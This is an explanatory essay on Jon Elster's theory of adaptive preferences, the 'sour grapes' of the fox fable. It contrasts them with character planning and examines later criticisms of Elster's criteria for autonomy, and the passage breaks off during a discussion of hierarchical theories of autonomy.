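# Sour grapes and character planning: Elster on adaptive preferences, and where planted desires fit

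## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is a preference that has come to fit what a person can get, or believes she can get, without her choosing or noticing the process. The Norwegian philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster gave the term this meaning in 1982, and philosophers now use it when they ask how much a person's wants should count, given how she came to have them. Elster called this process sour grapes. He distinguished it from character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her own desires, and much of the later debate is about whether he distinguished the two correctly.

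The name "sour grapes" comes from Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, which La Fontaine retold in verse. Elster opens his chapter *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) with La Fontaine's lines. A starving fox sees red, apparently ripe grapes high on a trellis. He wants to eat them but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this was not better than complaining.

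Utilitarians hold that the best policy produces the most welfare, and many measure welfare by how far people's wants are satisfied. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, asked why satisfied wants should be the measure of a good outcome if the available options had already shaped those wants. Suppose someone fences off the vine. The fox no longer wants grapes, so by this measure he loses nothing. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never have them. Anyone who defends the fence by pointing to his indifference is using an effect of the exclusion to justify the exclusion.

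Elster thought the problem affected every variety of utilitarianism and some rival theories, including John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls compares people by their share of "primary goods" such as income and liberties, which are useful whatever a person wants. But if one bundle has more income and another more liberty, someone has to judge which is better. Elster thought that judgment requires preferences, and those preferences may be adaptive too.

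Whether a preference is adaptive depends on its cause. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that a belief that some options are unavailable explains an adaptive preference, where one would expect the qualities of the options to explain it. A second fox, who has disliked grapes since he was a cub, may walk away from the same vine just as contented, but his preference is not adaptive. The first fox's preference would be adaptive even if he were wrong about his chances, for example because he hadn't seen a ladder behind the trellis.

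The fable fits the definition only roughly. As Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the grapes are not sour, so the fox is mistaken about them. He could instead have stopped wanting them while still seeing that they were ripe. Elster needs this second case because his subject is changes in what someone wants, not false beliefs about the world. Elster's human example fits better. An employee who has failed to get a promotion he coveted decides that the top job is not worth having anyway.

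### Where the idea came from

Elster drew on two bodies of work outside philosophy. One was the social psychology of Leon Festinger, who argued in the 1950s that people find it uncomfortable to hold clashing attitudes, a state he called cognitive dissonance, and tend to change something in their minds to reduce the discomfort. Elster applied this to wants. Wanting a great many things one cannot possibly achieve is very hard to live with, and if a mechanism of this kind relieves the tension by changing the wants, the result is an adaptive preference. A short entry in Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) credits Festinger with the whole idea and traces it to his work on a religious cult that went on flourishing after its doomsday prophecy failed. This gives Festinger too much credit, because the cult was coping with a failed prediction, which is a matter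 of belief rather than wants, and Elster's essay cites Festinger for the mechanism.

The other source was the French historian Paul Veyne, to whose *Le Pain et le Cirque* (1976) Elster acknowledged an "immense intellectual debt". Veyne studied relations of authority in classical antiquity, where subjects often glorified their rulers. Elster took from him the observation that people tend to adapt too far, becoming meeker than their situation requires and wanting less than they could have. He also followed Veyne in doubting that the rulers had deliberately made their subjects content, though this contentment was convenient for the rulers. On Elster's account, the subjects became content because they would have found constant frustration intolerable.

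Elster found almost nothing in economics to build on. A 1975 paper by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot had used the phrase "adaptive utility", but mostly for tastes that change as people learn about their options, which Elster regarded as a separate and largely harmless process.

Elster's 1982 essay appeared in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, a Cambridge University Press collection edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. A slightly different version became the third chapter of his book *Sour Grapes: Studies in the Subversion of Rationality* the following year. The argument barely changed, but Elster treated adaptive preferences in the essay as a difficulty for utilitarians and in the book as one of several ways in which a person's reasons for acting can go wrong. He presented the book as the companion to his earlier *Ulysses and the Sirens*, which dealt with people who choose their own constraints,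 as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. *Sour Grapes* is about the reverse case, in which constraints shape preferences.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the same term mainly for people who have adjusted to deprivation, such as women who grew up with few opportunities and say they want no more. They focus first on what such people lack, while Elster focuses on how a person's wants changed, so his sense of the term covers a disappointed executive as well as a hungry villager.

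### Preferences, options and utility

Elster states his argument in the vocabulary of economics, and most of it is simple.

A *preference* is a comparison between options. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee prefers tea, even when neither is available. A *preference ordering* is a full ranking of the options, such as a traveller's ranking of a hotel's sea-view room above its garden room, and the garden room above the one over the kitchen. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the textbook conditions on such a ranking. It must be complete, meaning that for any two rooms she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks sea above garden and garden above kitchen, she ranks sea above kitchen.

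The *feasible set* contains the options she can obtain, or believes she can. If another guest has taken the sea-view room, her feasible set shrinks to two options, and she takes the garden room because it is the better of the two. Her preference has not adapted, since she would still move to the sea-view room if it came free. Suppose that by the evening she no longer cares for sea views, only because she could not have the room, and would turn it down if the clerk offered it. Her ranking has now changed along with her options, and if she neither intended nor noticed the change, her new preference is adaptive.

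This matters to economists because their model keeps the two parts separate. As Mongin explains, the model assumes that a preference for *x* over *y* should not reverse merely because some third option *z* has become possible or impossible. When the price of coffee rises and people drink more tea, an economist can attribute the switch to the price only if tastes have stayed the same. If the higher price also makes people like coffee less, the switch has two causes, and the economist can't separate them using purchases alone. Some of Elster's cases directly violate the model's assumption.

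*Utility* represents preferences as numbers. *Ordinal* utility records only the ranking, like finishing places in a race, so one can give the three rooms 3, 2 and 1 or 90, 2 and 1 without changing the meaning. With *cardinal* utility, the sizes of the gaps also matter, as they do with finishing times. In the classical version Elster has in mind, one can also compare the numbers between people and add them up to get a society's total utility. He credits the philosopher G. A. Cohen with showing him how much this distinction matters. An ordinal utilitarian can report only that the fox ranked the grapes high before he gave up on them and low afterwards. A cardinal utilitarian can also ask in which state the fox is better satisfied, but Elster objects that he will sometimes get the wrong answer.

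Preferences can be *first-order* or *second-order*. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is first-order. Her wish to be rid of that desire is second-order, because it is about one of her own desires. Elster also calls such a wish a meta-preference. Character planning depends on wishes of this kind: the person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets about changing what she wants. The fox has no such plan and is moved by what Elster calls a drive, a non-conscious pull towards relief from frustration. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the head of the 1983 chapter, remarked that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism had he not reached it through an illusion about the grapes; a Buddhist would have worked on the desire itself.

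### Thin and broad rationality

Whether the fox is irrational depends on how broadly we define rationality. Elster's *Rationality* (1983, reissued 2016), the opening chapter of the book, distinguishes a thin theory of rationality from a broad one.

On the thin theory, rationality is consistency. A person's beliefs must not contradict one another, her desires must not conflict as they would in a circular ranking of hotel rooms, and her action must fit the beliefs and desires that are her reasons for it. The theory places no other limits on what she believes or wants. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are spies, wants to keep them awake, and plays the trumpet at midnight counts as rational. So does the clear-sighted fox, who believes that the grapes are ripe and out of reach, no longer wants to eat them, and leaves. At any one moment after his change of heart, his beliefs, desires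 and action are consistent.

The broad theory also looks at the beliefs and desires themselves. The extra requirement for beliefs is fairly clear. They should be grounded in the available evidence, but they need not be true. A passenger who reads on the station timetable that her train leaves at nine is rational to believe it, even if the company changed the time that morning. Elster wanted a requirement of about the same strength for desires. In a passage Mongin quotes, Elster looks for one that is stronger than consistency but weaker than ethical goodness. A rational desire may therefore be selfish or foolish, but it must be autonomous. Elster proposes that "autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief".

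The analogy, though attractive, is better supported for judgments than for desires, because we can assess judgments against evidence. It is much less obvious what standard we should use to assess desires, and the analogy does not supply one.

### Autonomy as what is left over

Philosophers ordinarily treat autonomy as a feature of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by motives that are one's own, rather than the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Elster applies the word to single desires, and his central case, the fox and the grapes, doesn't fit easily with the last part of that description. The trellis was external, but nobody manipulated the fox, and his desire changed because he could not tolerate frustration. If his new preference is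 not autonomous, then a desire can fail to be a person's own even when no external force has distorted it.

Elster said he did not know what makes a desire autonomous. In the 1982 essay he remarks that his account of freedom needs a criterion for autonomous wants, and then writes, "This I cannot provide." He could list many mechanisms that produce non-autonomous wants, but he could not say with any confidence that escaping all of them made a want autonomous.

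By 1983 Elster had settled for something very close to the inference he had declined to make. Colburn quotes the passage in *Sour Grapes* that treats autonomy as a "mere residual", what remains after removing the desires shaped by a short list of irrational mechanisms. Elster had first tried using people who seem to be in control of how their desires form as the standard, and had also tried defining autonomous desires as those a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified, but neither approach satisfied him.

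Colburn objects that the residual definition is circular. Elster wants to say that adaptive preferences are bad because they are not autonomous. But if "autonomous" only means "not produced by a mechanism on the list", then this only tells us that a listed mechanism produced them, not why that mechanism is on the list. Colburn allows that a positive account of autonomy might still emerge from studying the desires the list doesn't rule out, but he argues that Elster already needs such an account to decide which mechanisms to list.

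This objection to Elster's explanation seems right, but it does less damage to his classification. Doctors recognised many diseases before anyone had a satisfactory definition of health, and we can likewise be fairly sure that something has gone wrong with the fox without being able to say what a healthy desire is like. The lack of a definition matters more in cases on which people disagree. If a woman talks herself out of an ambition she cannot fulfil, knowing what she is doing and why, her wants have shrunk to fit her options just as the fox's did, and a definition by remainder does not settle whether her method belongs on the list.

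## How does sour grapes differ from character planning and other changes of taste?

A woman who has given up an ambition she could not fulfil may have resigned herself without noticing, learned something about the job that put her off it, or deliberately worked on her own desires. In each case she ends up wanting roughly what she can get. In his essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Elster tried to separate sour grapes from the changes of taste that people most easily confuse with it. Most of these changes resemble sour grapes either in their cause, the relief of frustration, or in their effect, a closer fit between wants and options. The longer list in the 1983 chapter, *Sour grapes*, includes manipulation, in which somebody else shapes the person's wants, but most of the entries concern changes that start with the person herself.

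### Wanting what is forbidden

Elster begins with the opposite of sour grapes, where people want a thing because they cannot have it, as in the saying that forbidden fruit is sweet. He calls such preferences *counteradaptive* because they move away from a person's options instead of towards them. His example is a man who prefers London while he lives in Paris, and prefers Paris once he has moved to London.

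Preferences like these can ruin a person. In Sen and Williams, Elster borrows a case from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, about someone so keen on novelty that she accepts a series of losses as improvements. In Elster's version, she owns two goods and always welcomes a trade that gives her more of whichever she has less of. She starts with 1/2 of the first good and 3/2 of the second. Someone offers her 3/4 and 1/2 instead, and she accepts. The second good is now the scarce one, so she accepts 1/4 and 3/4, and after that 3/8 and 1/4. Every two trades halve her stock of both goods.

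Elster compares her with a very conservative person who refuses the same trades in reverse. When he has 3/8 and 1/4, he turns down 1/4 and 3/4 because he would lose some of the good he has more of. Elster thinks this is close to sour grapes, because the man overvalues whatever he already has a lot of.

Elster also uses counteradaptive preferences to argue that non-conscious drives are real. Nobody could choose to have such preferences, he says, so some perverse drive must explain them. This seems too strong, since he concedes in a footnote to the same essay that they may be useful in a larger sense, because a moving target gives a person an incentive to keep going. A runner who knows this about herself might well decide to cultivate a preference for times she has not yet run. The woman with the two goods is a better case for Elster, since it is hard to see why anyone would choose her preferences.

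Mongin points out a different problem with the Paris and London example. The man can take a train from either city to the other, so both stay in his feasible set throughout and only his location changes. His preferences are *state-dependent*, meaning that they vary with his situation and not with the options open to him. Mongin thinks the true counterpart of the fox is the person who finds the grass greener on the other side of a fence, because that preference depends on what the fence puts out of reach. He complains that Elster introduces the distinction between states and feasible sets late in the chapter instead of starting with it.

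If someone puts a ladder against the trellis, the fox can reach the grapes, though they hang at the same height as before. If he then starts to want them again, his preference depended on what he could get, not on where the grapes were.

Elster argued in 1982 that the difference was only conceptual. We can describe living in the city as a single state or as a set of possible city lives from which a person chooses, and for many purposes either description will do. That is reasonable for someone who moves to the city and cannot easily go back. But Mongin is right that it does not apply to the man in Paris, who is not responding to any constraint.

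### The labourer who moves to the city

Learning also changes tastes, and from the outside it can look just like resignation. Elster's example is a labourer who stays on the land although factory work pays more, perhaps because he likes being his own master or because the things he buys are cheaper there. The standard view in economics is that moving to the city would make him worse off, since he prefers to stay. Elster quotes Amartya Sen's 1975 reply that people's tastes about where and how to live typically come from their past experience, so a man who is reluctant to move may not always dislike the city. Suppose he moves, and a year later he says he prefers the city.

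In Sen and Williams, Elster offers two explanations for the labourer's preference for the city. He may have learned what city life is like and found that he enjoys it, or he may have got used to the city and stopped caring for a life he no longer had. We can find out which by sending him back to the farm. If he soon prefers farming again, his liking for the city was adaptive, because it followed his circumstances. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something there, since he wouldn't forget it by leaving.

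The answer matters if his later approval is meant to justify the move. If his tastes adapt to wherever he lives, then after a year back on the farm he will approve of that move too, so the same argument would justify sending him in either direction.

Elster claims only that reversibility is what separates the two explanations in a case like this one. He does not treat it as a definition. Some addictions are irreversible, even though an addict need not have learned anything. A learned preference can also reverse, most obviously when the person learns still more about the alternatives. It can reverse in other ways too. For example, after ten years on the farm, the labourer might forget what he had liked about the city.

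His own account suggests a further exception. He allows that when a person's options change, her adaptive preferences may adapt again, or she may stop adapting altogether. Suppose the labourer had resigned himself to farm life, and the move ended his resignation. Back on the farm he would still want the city, and the test would count him as someone who had learned. That might be correct, since he has discovered that another life was possible for him. But the main change is that he no longer limits his wants to fit his circumstances, and the test cannot detect that.

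When a change of taste comes from learning, Elster wants to give it extra weight. Someone who has tried both lives is a better judge of them than someone who has tried one, and a government could let people experiment with new ways of living before they commit. He also saw a drawback, which he largely credits to Bernard Williams. People who had spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose between country and city with more information, but they would have "less substance as persons".

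Addiction is harder to separate from learning than from sour grapes. Deprivation usually makes a smoker want cigarettes more, at least for a while, whereas it made the fox stop wanting grapes. But addiction and learning can both create a lasting taste. Mongin asks whether a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside is addicted to country life or knows better than most people what he is choosing. Sending him back to the city would not settle the question, since he might long for the farm in either case.

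Elster uses the idea of a divided self to tell them apart. An addict often has a craving she wishes she did not have, while someone who has learned to like a thing need not be at odds with herself. Mongin finds the idea relevant but sketchy, and notes that it fits badly with the thin theory of rationality, which requires only consistency. A contented addict would also be a problem for the idea, because she does not wish her craving away.

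### Precommitment and changes before a choice

A person's wants can also match her options because she already knew what she wanted and removed the other options herself. Elster calls this *precommitment*, and the standard case is Ulysses at the mast. As in sour grapes, the best thing she can get is also the thing she wants most, but here her preference caused the restriction instead of adapting to it.

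Elster's example in Sen and Williams is marriage. Some couples marry to create a barrier to leaving on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be sure that they stay together out of love, not because they have adapted to having no way out. He doubts that a couple can have both kinds of assurance. A barrier that stops them from leaving for bad reasons may also keep them together for bad reasons. After some years the marriage may be producing the preference that originally led them to marry, in which case the precommitment has turned into sour grapes, perhaps without their noticing.

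The categories can also mix from the start. Mongin describes a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. Like Ulysses, he restricts his own options. Once he is there, his wants may adjust to the danger, as the fox's did to grapes he couldn't reach. If he asked for the posting in the hope that combat would make him braver, he was also using that adjustment to plan his own character. Elster's categories can describe each part of what the soldier does, but no single category covers all of it.

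The book also distinguishes sour grapes from a *prior change of attribute weights*, which happens before a choice between options that are all available. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats, one central and one spacious, and finds it painful because they seem about equally good. Without noticing, she starts to care more about space until the larger flat is clearly better, and she takes it with relief. Like the fox, she has escaped a tension through a change in her preferences that she did not choose. But her tension came from having to decide between two flats she could have had, while the fox's came from not being able to get what he wanted.

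### Misjudging the grapes or losing the taste for them

The last processes similar to sour grapes are rationalisation and wishful thinking. Both relieve frustration by changing how a person sees her situation, whereas sour grapes changes how much she values what is in it. We can tell La Fontaine's fox, who wrongly believes the grapes are unripe, from Elster's clear-sighted one by giving each a grape. La Fontaine's fox will discover his mistake and want the rest, while Elster's will agree that the grape is ripe and still not care for it.

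In Sen and Williams, Elster says the employee who missed his promotion might decide that the top job is not worth having, but he could also respond in two other ways. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, in which case he has misperceived his situation. Or he might rearrange his life to use the free time that his less prestigious job allows, which is character planning. A colleague who saw only that he had become cheerful again could not tell which of these had happened.

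Elster also argues that wishful thinking resembles sour grapes more closely than self-deception does. A woman may believe, with good evidence, that she is about to get a promotion, but she would have believed it without the evidence because she wants it to be true. Her belief is wishful thinking even though it is true and well supported, because wishful thinking, like an adaptive preference, is defined by its cause. Unlike a self-deceiver, she is not hiding anything from herself.

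Over time, wishful thinking and sour grapes can have opposite effects on frustration. *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States Army from the 1940s, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this by saying that where many men are promoted, the others overestimate their own chances. Elster suggests another explanation. Where promotion is rare, men may stop wanting it, as in sour grapes. When it becomes frequent enough, and depends on rules that apply to everyone, they allow themselves to want it again, and so they can be disappointed.

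The same finding fits both explanations, and Elster admits that they are not easy to separate. People want a promotion more when they think it likely, and they may think it likely partly because they want it. So a soldier's frustration could come from his expectations, his new wants, or both strengthening each other.

### Character planning

Character planning and sour grapes both start from an uncomfortable tension between what a person can do and what she would like to do. If she cannot change her options, the tension can end if her wants change. According to Elster, a drive may change them without her awareness, as happened to the fox, or she may change them herself by acting on a second-order desire.

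Elster models character planning on Stoic, Buddhist and Spinozist philosophy, along with psychological theories of self-control and the economist Thomas Schelling's "egonomics", the study of how people manage their own future behaviour. He says little about how the three philosophies differ, though each recommends working on something different. The Stoic Epictetus taught his students to distinguish what is up to them from what is not, and to desire only what is up to them. A Stoic who has missed a promotion would try to care about doing her present job well, which is up to her. Buddhists work on craving itself, which they regard as a source of suffering whether or not a person gets what she craves. Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* that an emotion stops being a passion once we form a clear idea of it. Elster's planner is perhaps closest to Spinoza, because she first works out why she is frustrated.

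One of the epigraphs to *Sour grapes* is the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept what we cannot change, courage to change what we can, and wisdom to know the difference. That wisdom matters for character planning because a person ought to check what her options are before she reshapes her desires to fit them. The fox never looked for another way to reach the grapes, such as a ladder. A planner can also be wrong about her options, but she has at least considered them, and if she later finds one she missed, she has a reason to change her plan.

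Elster thinks that someone who succeeds in planning her character can be fully free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had denied that freedom consists in satisfying one's desires, because then a person could become freer by getting rid of desires, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees with Berlin about the ruler, and would say the same about the fox, but he thinks Berlin failed to distinguish losing a desire in these ways from giving it up deliberately. A woman who consciously shapes herself to want only what she can get satisfies desires that are her own, and Elster is willing to call that freedom.

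Elster accepts that a planned desire may not be autonomous. A person can be addicted to will-power and go on disciplining herself because she cannot stop. Elster mentions such cases in Sen and Williams but does not think they are centrally important. He sets them aside a little too quickly, since his whole defence of planning depends on the second-order desire being sounder than the desire it corrects.

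### Upgrading, downgrading and overshoot

Elster thought that sour grapes tends to make the unavailable option look worse, while character planning tries to make the available one look better. In Sen and Williams, he imagines a man in a less than perfect marriage who can either dwell on the faults of the wise and beautiful women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Both will reduce his regret, but only the second makes his marriage more rewarding.

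Suppose a woman values the job she has at 5 and a job she cannot get at 10. Sour grapes lowers her valuation of the job she cannot get to 4, while character planning raises her valuation of the job she has to 9.

| | Job she has | Job she cannot get | How far her own job falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After sour grapes | 5 | 4 | nothing |
| After character planning | 9 | 10 | 1 |

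Sour grapes ends her frustration, and planning nearly ends it. But after sour grapes she still values her job at 5, while after planning she values it at 9. This is what Elster means when he says that planning leaves a person "cardinally better off". Her ranking of the two jobs wouldn't show this gain, because it is the same after planning as it was at the start.

Sour grapes also leaves her better off, because relief from frustration is itself a benefit, but planning benefits her more. If each point of shortfall lowers her welfare by half a point, she starts at 2.5. Sour grapes raises her to 5, and planning raises her to 8.5.

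Mongin has a more serious objection. Ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so we can't use it to tell whether one option has gone up or the other has come down. Suppose sour grapes had been milder and cut the second job only to 6. The woman would then value the two jobs at 5 and 6, while the planner values them at 9 and 10. Adding 4 to both of the first woman's numbers gives the planner's, and in ordinary utility theory adding the same amount to every value changes nothing, so the two women would have the same preferences even though they seem to have done opposite things.

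Elster can reply that he is using the older, classical kind of utility, which allows us to compare levels of satisfaction. But we would still need a way to measure those levels. We could use a third thing as a benchmark, such as an evening with friends that the woman has always valued at 3. If her present job has risen from slightly better than such an evening to much better, she has upgraded the job. This only works if she likes the evenings as much as she did before, however, and a person who has reorganised her life around a less demanding job may well have come to enjoy her evenings more. So the contrast between upgrading and downgrading makes sense but is difficult to check.

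Elster also says that sour grapes tends to *overshoot*. A planner can in principle adjust her wants to fit her options exactly, but people with sour grapes often change their wants more than they need to, as Veyne's subjects did. In the table, the woman's frustration would have ended if the value of the second job had fallen from 10 to 5, but it fell to 4.

People may overshoot partly because they adapt to what they think they can get. Elster drew on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne for the idea that where few people rise in society, everyone else expects not to rise at all. If one labourer's son in fifty becomes a clerk but the other families believe that none ever will, they will fit their wants to a chance of zero and want less than their real chances would justify. A false belief would then cause some of the overshoot, which would make sour grapes harder to separate from misperception than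 the list of entries suggests.

Mongin regards overshoot as one of the more promising parts of Elster's scheme, because it connects how a preference changed with how far it moved, which we might identify separately. If unplanned changes regularly went too far and planned ones did not, we would learn something about how minds work from the classification. But Elster reports no test, and mixed cases would make one hard to carry out. Mongin returns to his soldier, who may come back from the front excessively indifferent to suffering and danger. Both a plan and an unplanned adjustment produced this indifference, so it is not evidence for or against Elster's view.

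Finally, sour grapes and character planning differ in how much frustration they leave. Elster thought some frustration was better than none, because he believed that happiness needs both satisfaction and expectation, and that each strengthens the other. He quotes Leibniz and Bertrand Russell in support. A good planner would therefore keep her wants a little ahead of her means. In the table, she still rates the job she cannot get slightly above the one she has, and on Elster's view she may be happier for having something to hope for. Sour grapes takes her from too much frustration to less than would be good for her.

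Elster disagrees here with one of his own models, the Buddhists, whom he takes to see frustration only as a source of misery. He calls that view "bad psychology", but his only evidence against it is his two quotations, and it is easy to think of people who would gain nothing from a small, permanent disappointment. The claim that planning can improve on sour grapes does not depend on rejecting the Buddhist view, since a planner who wanted no frustration could raise the value she places on her present job to 10.

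None of these contrasts defines the difference. Colburn reads the remarks on overshooting and upgrading as descriptions of what usually happens, and says that some philosophers have mistaken them for the distinction itself. Elster says in the 1982 essay that in general we can tell sour grapes from character planning only by looking at how the wants formed. For example, a woman who lists everything wrong with a job she cannot get, in order to stop wanting it, is planning her character even though she does so by downgrading the job. Bovens (1992) instead looks for the difference in the result, arguing in *Sour grapes and character planning* that only planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences.

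### What cannot be planned

Some states of mind tend to disappear when a person aims at them. Someone who tries hard to act naturally will act stiffly, and someone trying to fall asleep will probably stay awake. Elster calls these "states that are essentially by-products". They usually result only from things we do for some other reason. A person may gain self-respect by finishing a difficult piece of work, for example, but she is unlikely to gain it if she took on the work only for that purpose.

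Leslie Farber, whom Elster cites in Sen and Williams, had noticed this earlier. He wrote about "willing what cannot be willed", such as belief, sleep and happiness. Elster extends the idea to states that we try to produce in others by telling them to have them. If a man orders his wife to be spontaneous, she cannot obey him, because whatever she does next she will be doing on command. Paul Watzlawick and other psychiatrists in Palo Alto had studied such orders.

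By-products limit character planning because a planner may want some of them. The hardest case is wanting not to want something. A woman who has resolved to stop caring about a promotion may ask herself every evening whether she still cares, and so keep thinking about it. Mongin lists the absence of will among the things that, on Elster's account, nobody can will. This may be one reason planners do better to upgrade. The woman can join a choir that rehearses on evenings when a senior manager would be working late, and if she comes to love singing, she may go weeks without thinking about the promotion.

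An obvious objection is that people do bring about such states on purpose by indirect means. Someone who cannot make herself sleep can take a sleeping pill. Mongin reports that Elster was torn between a general claim that these states are beyond deliberate control and counterexamples that depend on how the action leads to the state. Elster left the question open. Mongin would have liked him to sort by-product states into kinds and then ask which of them people can reach indirectly, which would have helped with character planning in particular. A sleeping pill works whether or not the person remembers why she took it, but a plan to become indifferent to a promotion may fail as long as she remembers it.

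In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster wrote that in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he had been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters, and that he now saw hubris in the belief that anyone can be the master of her own soul. He still treated character planning as the respectable alternative to sour grapes. But character planning requires more than Ulysses's plan did, because Ulysses only needed his crew to tie him up and keep him tied, and did not have to stop wanting to hear the Sirens.

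## What does it mean for a preference to form behind a person's back?

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by how a person's wants formed, but he spends only a few lines on how to recognize the difference. In the Sen and Williams volume, he calls sour grapes a causal process that takes place "behind my back" and attributes it to something like a drive rather than a second-order desire. His method may explain the brevity. Mongin describes him as starting from the thin theory of rationality and departing from it only in deliberately limited ways.

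Elster seems to have regarded these descriptions as different ways of stating the same distinction. Colburn finds three different claims in them: that the change was caused and not intended, that the person was unaware of it, and that it did not come from a preference about her own preferences. One of these claims can be true of a change when the others are false, so we need to know which of them matters.

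A good criterion has to distinguish the fox's change of preference from the planner's and explain why the fox's is worse for autonomy.

### Caused or intended

In his 1983 book, Elster calls sour grapes a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with planning, which uses "conscious strategies of liberation". Colburn objects that planning is causal too. When a woman joins a choir to stop caring about a promotion, her decision causes her to turn up every Tuesday, the singing causes her to enjoy herself, and the enjoyment causes her to think less about the promotion. Her plan could not work if her decision had no effects. Elster could avoid this objection only by claiming that planners escape physical determinism, and he never argues for that.

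Georg Henrik von Wright, whose view Raatikainen describes, held that we cannot explain human action causally and must understand it through the beliefs and desires to which it is logically connected. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reasons can also be causes of what she does. But even if von Wright was right, his view does not support Elster's contrast, because the woman's growing indifference to promotion is not an action, though joining the choir is. Elster himself, in a passage that *How to make no sense of Marx* quotes, proposes causal explanations for desires and beliefs, and intentional explanations for the actions that follow from them. On that scheme, even a desire that someone planned to have has a causal explanation.

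Elster probably meant something more modest. When he calls wishful thinking causal in Sen and Williams, he means that the person is not trying to deceive herself. In the same sense, sour grapes is "purely" causal because no intention to change the preference helps cause the change. This distinguishes the fox from the woman in the choir, but it also groups many harmless changes with the fox's. The labourer who moved to the city and learned to enjoy it had not intended to enjoy it, and Elster wants to give preferences like his extra weight.

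Colburn also quotes Elster as saying that in sour grapes the source of the change "is not in the person". This is hard to reconcile with the 1982 essay, which distinguishes sour grapes from manipulation because sour grapes is endogenous, meaning it arises within the person. The fox's own frustration changed his preference. The height of the trellis was external to him, but the constraints on a character planner are usually external too.

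Tore Sandven criticised Elster's opposition between intentional action and "pure causality" in a 1995 paper. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, Sandven (1999) argues that autonomy and rationality are compatible with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve. He thinks Elster sees a conflict because Elster has a defective conception of human experience and rationality, and he finds the same defects in rational choice theory generally.

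This is too strong as an account of Elster, since he allows a planner to fit her desires to her options and remain autonomous. But Sandven is right to be suspicious of the opposition between plan and mechanism, because much of ordinary experience falls between the two. Suppose a violinist injures her hand, can no longer give concerts, and starts teaching because she needs the money. Ten years later she would not go back to performing. She never planned to change, and her wants have followed her options, as the fox's did. But she was paying attention all that time, and she can explain what she has come to value in teaching. Elster would have to ask whether she had learned something or resigned herself, and she may have done both.

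### Unaware or aware

The most natural meaning of "behind my back" is that the person does not notice the preference forming. Colburn finds this more plausible than the causal reading, but he points out that most preferences form unconsciously. Few people have to cultivate a desire to eat lunch or go to bed. If unawareness were enough to make a preference non-autonomous, the desires to eat and sleep would nearly always be non-autonomous.

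Elster could answer that hunger does not depend on what food is available. An adaptive preference forms unconsciously and also follows the person's options, while hunger only forms unconsciously. This separates hunger from adaptive preferences but does not explain what is wrong with sour grapes. Hunger forms unconsciously and character planning fits wants to options, yet both are harmless, so we need some reason to think that combining these features does harm. Sometimes the combination is harmless too, as when children who wish they could fly gradually lose the wish as they grow up. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), notes that even Martha Nussbaum, a leading critic of adaptive preferences, thinks we are better off for having adapted in this way.

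It is also unclear what the person has to be aware of. The fox knows that he does not want the grapes. A more observant fox might remember wanting them that morning, and a very observant one might notice that he lost interest just when he gave up jumping. Elster's planner has to know even more, because she understands her frustration before she acts on it.

Many people fall somewhere between the fox and the planner. Breakey mentions the person who tells himself to grow up, burns his old photographs, or summons the will to get out of the house. Such a person is consciously working on his own desires, though without anything like a Stoic's programme of training, and Breakey sees no reason why this much awareness should not count towards autonomy. If awareness is what matters, the difference between sour grapes and planning is a matter of degree.

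Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, treats sour grapes as something people do to themselves wilfully but often unconsciously, so it may take an outsider to see what they are doing. If he is right, the fox in some sense intended his change of heart without being aware of it. The fox would then be a planner on the causal reading but not on the awareness reading. Elster would probably reply that a drive can relieve frustration without any hidden intention to relieve it, and his account of the fox is simpler for that reason.

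### Drives or meta-preferences

Elster also distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by whether drives or meta-preferences shape a person's preferences. Colburn examines this version of the distinction at greatest length because it could draw on an established theory of autonomy.

That theory began with Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argued that persons, unlike other animals, care about which of their desires move them to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to win, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. Gerald Dworkin built on this idea by defining autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Philosophers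 call such theories hierarchical.

Dworkin published that definition in 1988, too late for Elster to have used it, though Dworkin had expressed similar ideas since 1976. Colburn works out how Elster might have applied it. Elster would have to say that sour grapes leaves a person with a preference that she would reject if she considered it in light of her second-order preferences. For example, an employee who has lost interest in the top job might want to be ambitious, and be dismayed to find how easily she gave up. Elster could not say that sour grapes is bad merely because one first-order desire has altered another, since that also happens when someone who wants to sleep better loses her taste for late coffee, and Dworkin has no objection to that.

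But this makes the verdict depend on her second-order preferences. A colleague who lost interest in the same way might want above all to be content, and would be delighted to learn what had happened to him. The hierarchical account would count his preference as autonomous but not hers, although both arose from the same drive.

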